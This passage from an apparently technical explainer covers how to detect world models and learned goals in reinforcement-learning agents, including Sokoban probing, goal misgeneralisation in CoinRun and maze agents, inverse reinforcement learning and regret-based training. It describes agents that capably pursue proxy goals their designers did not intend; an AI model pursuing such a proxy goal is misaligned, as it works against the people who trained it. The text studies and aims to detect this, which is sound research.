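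Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. The weights encode where a move leads, whereas the delivery robot's table of Q-values did not record that a left turn leads to s1. The researchers also used this finding to get an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls) to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

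They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, but they found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. All five have a memory in the shape of the board, which makes a plan much easier to find. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a ResNet, a common type of image network without such a memory. They also report preliminary probing results in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

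### What probing requires

To probe the delivery robot's policy network, a researcher might guess that it represents the depot where the trip will end. They would record many trips, label each step with the depot the robot eventually reached, and train a probe to predict that label from the network's activations. This requires access to the activations and enough recorded trips, and collecting those trips usually requires access to the building or a simulator.

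Probing also requires a good guess about which concepts the network represents. A failed probe shows only that the network doesn't store the concept in a form that this probe can read. In Sokoban the guess was relatively easy because the game takes place on a grid and the important events are moves and pushes. An investigator studying an agent that controls a power station or trades shares would have many more candidate concepts and less idea which ones matter.

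However, a successful probe could distinguish what the agent expects from what will happen. If the holder trained the probe before hall s1 was rerouted, the probe might still read "depot A" at the junction while the robot carries its parcel to C.

### Asking an agent to choose

The other approach uses only the agent's behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal along with their observations. They proved that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an investigator can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

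Suppose the delivery robot is an agent of this kind and the floor at the junction is slippery. A left turn takes the robot into hall s1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise it slides into s2. Suppose also that the robot returns to the junction after each delivery, since the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. The investigator doesn't know the 0.7 and wants to find it.

The robot starts in hall s2, and the investigator gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it goes left first, at most 7 of its next 10 left turns at the junction must end in s1. If it goes right first, more than 7 of the 10 must end in s1. After its first move, the robot can only make the turns, and chance determines where they end. A competent robot therefore picks the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so the investigator needs to see only the first move.

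The investigator repeats the question with other thresholds. The chances below come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in 10 independent attempts.

| Threshold | Chance of at most this many | Chance of more | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

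The robot's choice switches at 7, so the estimate is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The investigator has measured how slippery the floor is without seeing the robot turn at the junction. The investigator can estimate the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

### How accurate the estimate is

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of each estimate is at most

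√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true transition probability. The *goal depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence the agent can handle. Each attempt has two subgoals (taking the action in the right state and getting the required outcome), and the first move adds one, so 10 attempts need a depth of 21. The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

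For a perfect agent with P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. After asking about sequences of 25 attempts, the investigator would know only that the probability is within 0.1 of the estimate. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take a depth of n = 5,001. Making the agent less reliable by raising δ to 0.5, with n still at 51, increases the bound only from 0.1 to 0.14.

The bound is least useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error for a perfect agent with a goal depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not need to learn about unlikely transitions at all. An accident that happens once in a hundred trips could be one of these. The bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1, as it is everywhere in the robot's original building.

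The original proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that chose its first move by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

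Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The slippery-floor question allows every possible order of successes and failures, or 1,024 sequences for 10 attempts. A simpler question lets the robot choose between three successes in a row and a single failure. With P at 0.7, these have probabilities of 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect robot chooses the successes. If the investigator asks for four successes instead of three, their probability falls to 0.240 and the robot chooses the failure. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

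The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent could therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent need not know the underlying world. This matters for robots with cameras, whose designers often have to specify goals in terms of images.

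### Agents that don't meet the conditions

Real agents do well at some goals and very badly at others. If an agent always fails at even one of the goals, δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that each failed completely at some goals, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. With goals of depth 50, the error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly, so most of what remained probably came from the agents' incomplete knowledge of the environment.

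These model-based agents learned a transition function and planned with it, but the extraction method had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to exist, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent has one.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that real agents are better at some tasks than others. They prove that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, any imperfect agent of a common type will do badly at some of them, whatever failure rate one allows. They therefore test one transition at a time. They ask the agent a set of either-or questions about the transition, calculate the range of probabilities that its answers imply, and certify the transition if the true probability is in that range. In their experiment, the guaranteed maximum error for certified transitions with n = 100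 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound.

The investigator must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, so the procedure can check what the agent knows but can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar environment works. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent found nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with a learned model.

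Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An investigator therefore can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model of the environment or uses a correct one badly.

The rerouted hall raises a similar problem. A goal-conditioned robot that learned the old building would answer every question as if s1 still led to depot A. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standards of its own model, their method returns that model instead of the true transition function. That would suit someone asking what the robot expects, but the answers alone don't show whether they describe the old building or the present one.

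### Agents with immediate goals or a single reward

The theorem also needs goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Their proof, like that of the value-ambiguity theorem, depends on a tie, since all actions have the same effects and every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. This rules out a general guarantee that the probabilities can be recovered, but an investigator might still learn something about them from a particular agent with immediate goals. For example, if an optimal robot turns left when the goal is to be in s1 next, then turning left is at least as likely as turning right to get it there.

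The greater obstacle for most people who hold a model-free agent is that the theorem covers only agents that accept many goals. The delivery robot from the earlier sections learned from one reward function and has no input for a goal, so the investigator can't test it with different goals. The investigator can learn only its policy, which is to turn left at the junction, go forward in s1 and turn left in s2.

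On the slippery floor, that policy contains no information about how slippery the floor is. If a left turn reaches s1 with probability P and s2 otherwise, its value is

0.9 × (10P + 5(1 − P)) = 4.5 + 4.5P

Turning right is worth 4.5, and turning left is worth at least that much for any P from 0 to 1. The robot would behave the same way on a dry floor as on one where it slid into s2 nine times out of ten, so someone who had only its policy could not work out P. Its Q-values are more informative. When P is 0.7, turning left is worth 7.65, and someone who also knew the rewards and where the robot might end up could solve for P from that value.

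### Model-free training and its results

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any agent that can handle enough long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. This is true in the sense that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it would resemble a model and the agent wouldn't predict anything when it looked up a move. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

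The Sokoban research supports the narrower but more concrete claim that an agent trained with a model-free method learned an incomplete model of its game. The researchers located the parts of the network that encode where moves lead, changed them, and saw the agent's behaviour change. Calling the trained agent "model-free" is therefore misleading, even though the term accurately describes its training. This evidence comes from one game and mostly one type of network.

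The two methods can also give different results. An agent might know its environment well but plan badly. Querying its choices would then underestimate its knowledge, while a probe might still find it. An investigator who queries the agent doesn't have to guess how the network stores its knowledge, but does have to know which states and actions to ask about. Querying would also work on an agent whose owner keeps the weights secret.

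The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban agents, because they learned from a single reward function, just like the delivery robot. They probably differ from the robot because their training was more varied. The training set contained 900,000 levels with different layouts, too many for the network to memorise a route through each, so it had to learn something about how moves work in general. The delivery robot was trained in only one building, where three memorised choices are enough. Knowing how varied the training was therefore gives a holder some idea, before training any probes, of whether the network is likely to contain a model.

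## Finding out which goal the agent has learned

A probe that reads "depot A" when the robot is at the junction shows where it will take its parcel. To predict what the robot would do if the building changed, we would also need to know why the robot chose depot A.

Suppose the designers wanted the robot to deliver to whichever depot displays a green sign. A delivery there earns 10, and a delivery anywhere else earns nothing. The robot's camera can see the sign from the junction. Throughout training, the sign hung at depot A. Someone then moves it to depot B, so a left turn is now worth 0 and a right turn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot turns left, drives smoothly down hall s1 and leaves the parcel at depot A.

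Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to maximise something other than the reward its designers trained it on. The training reward is the *intended objective*, and the reward the agent appears to maximise is the *behavioural objective*. The robot's intended objective is to deliver to the green sign, but its behavioural objective might be to deliver to depot A.

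A robot that had lost its competence might instead stop at the junction or drive into a wall because its network can't correctly process a sign in a new place. A wrongly specified reward is a third problem. If the designers had forgotten about the sign and written code that gave a reward of 10 for reaching depot A, the robot would earn full reward for going to the wrong place, and someone could find the mistake by reading the code. In goal misgeneralisation, the code is correct and the reward drops when the sign moves. A drop in reward alone doesn't identify the cause, so the lower scores on modified Atari games described earlier could reflect lost competence, a wrong goal or both.

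Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed program with no goal. If the first explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, one policy kept walking to the goal's old position, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

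A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that if an agent plans with a learned model and a mistaken learned reward, an ordinary improvement, such as making the model more accurate, helps it reach the wrong outcome more reliably. They think a model-free policy could also represent goals implicitly in its weights, but they consider it an open question how much existing policies do this.

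### Why training scores cannot reveal the goal

As long as the sign hangs at depot A, "10 at the green sign" and "10 at depot A" give the same reward on every trip. Under both, a left turn is worth 9 and a right turn is worth 0. A robot that follows the sign and a robot that heads for depot A would get identical scores, however many trips the designers recorded. The designers could not tell the two robots apart with held-out test trips from the same building either.

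*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation an agent pursuing one goal would score very badly on the other. A training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and acts optimally in training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that such an agent exists but doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce it.

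Langosco and colleagues expect that whether an agent learns the intended goal or a *proxy*, a goal that goes along with the intended one during training, depends on which is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent reward. They also list two conditions for an agent to misgeneralise its goal. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, which it can then use to pursue a wrong goal in new places, and there must be a proxy that stops matching the intended objective later. Most real problems meet both conditions.

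The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the sign hung at depot B on 2% of training trips, a robot that always turned left would average 0.98 × 9 = 8.82, compared with 9 for a robot that followed the sign. Someone watching the average could easily attribute the 0.18 difference to incomplete training.

### CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on games adapted from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates every level. The agents saw thousands of layouts, so they couldn't succeed by memorising routes. In each game, the researchers changed one thing between training and testing.

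| Game | What earns reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
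| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin. Some coins lie in its path anyway, so the researchers also measured how often it would run into an invisible coin. It missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a slight effect. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent reached the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a simple script that moved right and jumped at random reached it in 55.5%. They thought the agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles.

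When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test levels. In the cheese maze, the position of the cheese had to vary more. The researchers placed it at random within a region in the top-right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until they had made that region quite large.

In the maze with a line, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In training, the rewarded object was both yellow and a line, so nothing indicated which property mattered.

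The keys-and-chests agent shows that a proxy can begin as a useful step. Collecting every key is a good way to open chests when keys are scarce. The agent still went out of its way to collect keys when they were plentiful and half of them were useless. The game displays pictures of the keys the agent already has in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures.

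### Colour, shape and the random seed

The yellow gem result might suggest that agents generalise by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original program shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which makes lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze in which both shapes were always visible.

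Most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of training levels.

The explanation is that computers store each image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a high number in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid will notice a green line, which looks like a preference for shape, while one that relies on the red grid will go to the yellow gem. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had the agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents' choices in this test accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly they preferred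 the yellow gem to a red line, so other factors matter too. In another set of 512 agents, trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found more consistent behaviour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested each agent on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. For each agent, they gave higher scores to the objects it was more likely to choose. Scores fitted on some pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. The agents had consistent preferences even though training had never required them to choose between objects.

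In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Preferences also depended on training history, and goals learned early could persist through later training. Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, so someone who knows that history may be able to guess the agent's goal reasonably well. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest testing the particular agent, since another agent from the same training program may behave differently.

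### What the critic's values show

Someone who has the full archive might hope to skip these tests and infer the goal from the critic, which estimates future reward. If the critic gives a high value to states with a coin, the agent has presumably learned to seek the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tried this with the CoinRun agent by comparing the critic's values on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In training, reward was always close when the agent was near the end wall, so the critic could estimate reward accurately without detecting the coin.

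The critic's values suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent with the critic's apparent goal would have stopped there or come back. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right (n = 114), so the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

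Moving right and reaching the wall are both good solutions to the training task. The actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions, and moving right was always a good way to reach the wall in training levels, so training didn't correct the difference between the two. Langosco and colleagues point out that a critic could even learn the true value function while the actor pursues something else. A Q-learning agent can't have this kind of disagreement because it takes the action with the highest Q-value, though those values may still track a proxy.

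### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Its main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. With the original rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for depots A, B and C, the robot turns left at s0 and left again if it finds itself in s2. This shows only that A is worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 8 would fit equally well. So would a reward of 0 for every delivery, since every policy is then optimal.

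*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. No test can remove *representational* ambiguity. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state's reward in a task that never ends, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The resulting rewards express the same goal, so the holder doesn't need to tell them apart. The all-zero reward also remains possible after any test. *Experimental* ambiguity is between rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation arises from this second kind, which testing in new environments can reduce.

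In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This choice limits how much larger the reward at x can be.

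The same approach can measure how much depot B is worth to a delivery robot that has learned to cope with many buildings. The investigator lengthens hall s1 by k steps, which reduces the value of turning left to 9 × 0.9ᵏ, while turning right is still worth 4.5. The robot still turns left with six extra steps, when left is worth 4.78, but turns right with seven, when left is worth 4.30. If A is worth 10, B must therefore be worth between 4.78 and 5.31. To calculate this range, the investigator needs to know the discount factor and that the extra steps earn no reward.

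An investigator who controls the transitions between states can discover an agent's unknown goal. This reverses the method of Richens and colleagues, who gave an agent known goals to discover unknown transition probabilities. Amin and Singh prove that if the investigator can set the transitions freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The investigator finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between staying in a third state and a gamble between those two. The investigator adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which gives the value of the third state.

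When an investigator can only move walls, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They tested this on 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. With a single maze, even the best choice of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 on some square. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if an agent's training also rewards some randomness in its actions, its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

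All these guarantees assume that the agent acts well, by the standards of one fixed reward, in every environment the investigator tries, but model-free agents often don't. The original robot, with its small table of Q-values, would look up 9 for a left turn however long the hall became. An investigator who assumed the robot was acting optimally would conclude that depot B was worth almost nothing to it, when in fact the robot had never learned about long halls.

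### When the environment's transitions change

Knowing the agent's Q-values as well as its behaviour narrows down the possible reward functions. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains if the reward can depend on which next state occurs. The earlier calculation of rewards from Q-values gives only the average reward over the possible next states.

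On the slippery floor from the previous section, an agent that turns left reaches s1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides into s2. Suppose one reward function gives 0 for the turn in either case, and another gives 3 for reaching s1 and −7 for sliding into s2. The second gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so both produce the same Q-values, including 7.65 for turning left.

If the floor gets wetter and the probability of reaching s1 falls to 0.4, the two rewards call for different actions.

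| Reward for the left turn | Value of left at 0.7 | Value of left at 0.4 | Value of right | Best turn at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in either case | 7.65 | 6.3 | 4.5 | left |
| 3 for s1, −7 for s2 | 7.65 | 3.3 | 4.5 | right |

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions change, a reward that fits the old Q-values perfectly can have any average value. A reward inferred in a simulator is therefore not guaranteed to be correct in a real building that works slightly differently. This result depends on rewards that vary with the next state, because the Q-values leave no ambiguity about a reward that depends only on the state and action.

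Other differences are harmless. In the original building, a reward of 3.6 for entering s1 followed by 6 for delivering to A is worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9, the same as a single reward of 10 at the depot, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two reward functions differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state and 0 to states where the task ends. Here it is 4 for s1 and 0 elsewhere. Potential shaping does not change the best policy in any environment, so a holder who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore it.

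### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-maze agents. The agent has a network of 3.5 million parameters and was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region.

They first looked at the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region. Each maze had a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese along the path.

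The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. There might therefore be no single reward function for a holder to find that explains all the agent's behaviour.

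They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at pictures of the channels, they found 11 with high numbers at the position of the cheese. They tested these by *resampling* them, which means replacing their numbers with those from another maze. If the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, resampling should affect the agent's choice only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. Because resampling sometimes had an effect even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels probably also carry a little other information.

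The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing the network, without retraining it. They changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting one position in one of the channels to 5.5, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position.

The edits gave only partial control over the agent. It sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and the edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the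 network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

A different kind of edit had similarly uneven effects. The researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar edit for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

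These edits are better evidence about the goal than a probe, because they change what the agent does. But the researchers needed the weights, thousands of mazes and a goal with a visible position on a grid. They also already suspected that the goal was either the cheese or the corner.

### Policies in the form of decision trees

Designers can make the goal easier to find by choosing a more readable kind of policy. Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong agents' shortcut by converting a policy into a decision tree. Marton (2026) instead trains a decision tree directly as the policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which avoids losing information in a conversion. In a case study on DistShift, a small grid-navigation task, Marton could see from the tree that the policy had learned the wrong goal.

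A tree for the delivery robot might check whether the robot is at the junction and, if so, turn it left. No branch would check for the green sign, so a reader could predict the failure without moving the sign. This works only if the inputs are quantities with clear meanings, such as positions and distances. Marton notes that tree-based models struggle with images and text, and designers often choose a neural network because they need to handle these inputs.

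### Training methods that reduce the risk

The simplest remedy is to include training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, as Langosco and colleagues did with 2% of CoinRun levels. But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three small grid games and varied the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

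They also prove why separating levels may not help if they are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of separating levels is no more than ε, a policy that pursues only the proxy can meet this criterion. One example is the robot that always turned left, which averaged 8.82 out of 9.

Their alternative is to train on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and what the agent earned. The robot that always turns left has a regret of 0 with the sign at depot A and 9 with the sign at B. An adversary, a second program that chooses levels to maximize regret, would therefore keep choosing levels with the sign at B until the robot learned to follow the sign. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent's average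 return will be within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible method avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even with only 1 separating level in 100,000. When the method used the best return the agent had achieved so far in each level, it did worse in the keys and chests game than ordinary training did. The agent rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the adversary passed over the separating levels. An adversary also can't select levels that never occur, unless it can edit existing levels to create them. And the reward has to be correct in the separating levels, which may be cases the designers never considered.

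Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm. Their agent observed 50 levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward. The algorithm produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at a typical picture for each and chose the coin reward, and the agent trained further on it.

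| CoinRun policy | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right and jumps at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| New agent, using the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| New agent, after a person chose the reward | 71.7% |

One answer from a person clearly helped, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The agent also needed access to the new kind of level before deployment.

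Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. They ran a partly trained cheese-maze agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and asked the model to choose the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs. They then trained a reward function on its answers and used it for the rest of the agent's training, in the original mazes. The agent generalised better for seven of the cheese-region sizes they tested. It did not improve when the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, because those mazes never separated the two goals.

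### Testing an agent for its goal

Someone who has the agent but can't retrain it can still test which goal it has learned. The first step is to list everything that coincided with reward during training, such as positions, colours, directions and useful intermediate steps. A language model can help make this list. When Nait El Barj and Sautory gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's runs and a description of the maze, its responses to 80% of their queries identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

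The next step is to find situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. For the robot with the green sign, these might include reaching the sign, depot A or the left-hand hall.

| Candidate goal | Training building | Sign moved to B | Sign at B, depots A and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green sign | left | right, then left | right, then left |
| Depot A | left | left | right, then right |
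| Left-hand hall | left | left | left |

Moving the sign shows whether the robot follows it, but only the last layout distinguishes between all three candidate goals. The holder should run each layout many times under different starting conditions, since an agent may pursue different goals in different situations. If the robot stalls or wanders, the trial shows lost competence and provides little evidence about the goal.

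The holder also needs to know how often the agent would reach an object by accident. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

If the archive includes a critic, the holder can record the critic's values in the same layouts, with and without the sign in view. When those values and the robot's route support the same candidate goal, the holder has two pieces of evidence for it, though gaps in the training they share may affect both. When they differ, as they did at the permeable wall, the route better predicts where the robot will take the next parcel.

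## What stops working when the reward or the environment changes

Once the holder knows which goal the robot has learned, they may want to give it a different one, or use it in a building that has changed since training. The first thing to check is whether the change alters the best policy. If it doesn't, the robot may still work without retraining, even though its stored values will no longer be accurate.

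### Changes that leave the best policy intact

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Many changes to a single reward also leave it unchanged. If the reward at depot A drops from 10 to 6, the true value of a left turn falls to 5.4, which is still more than the 4.5 for a right turn. The robot's stored value of 9 is now too high, but the robot still makes the best choice.

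Potential shaping, the bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) described earlier, is also safe, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Suppose the owner sets Φ to 10 in hall s2 and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it enters s2 and loses 10 on its next move. A right turn is worth 9 + 0.9 × (5 − 10) = 4.5, as before. The same cancellation happens at every state the agent passes through, leaving only the Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. If the owner had added the bonus of 9 without the later deduction, a right turn would have been worth 13.5 and the best policy would have changed.

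Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best choice if the task never ends or if every trip takes the same number of moves. In the original building all trips take two moves, so an extra c per move adds 1.9c to the value of both turns. Suppose hall s1 is four moves longer. A left turn is then worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, which is still more than the 4.5 for a right turn. If the owner now subtracts 1 from the reward for each move to save battery, the value of the six-move trip to A falls by about 4.7 to 1.2, and the value of the two-move trip to B falls by 1.9 to 2.6, so the robot should now turn right.

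A constant bonus can do more damage. If the robot can wait at the junction, an extra 2 per move makes it best never to deliver anything, because waiting forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 12.8 for a delivery to A in the original building.

A model-free agent's files don't record where each action leads or how long each trip takes. Anyone checking a reward change other than scaling or potential shaping needs that information.

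### How a new reward reaches the junction

Suppose the reward at depot A changes to 2, so that a left turn is worth only 1.8. The owner of a model-based robot can edit that one reward, but a Q-learning robot has to learn about the change by making deliveries.

Engineers might first start the robot in hall s1 again and again, until Q(s1, forward) has fallen to 2. The robot's value for turning left at the junction is still 9, because Q-learning corrects only the entry for the state and action the robot has just used. When the robot next starts from the junction, it turns left and makes this correction, with a step size of 0.5:

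Q(s0, left) ← 9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 9) = 5.4

This is still above 4.5, so the robot turns left again and the value falls to 3.6. It turns right only on the third trip.

If the robot makes full trips from the start, it takes longer:

| Trip to depot A | Q(s0, left) afterwards | Q(s1, forward) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 2.5 |

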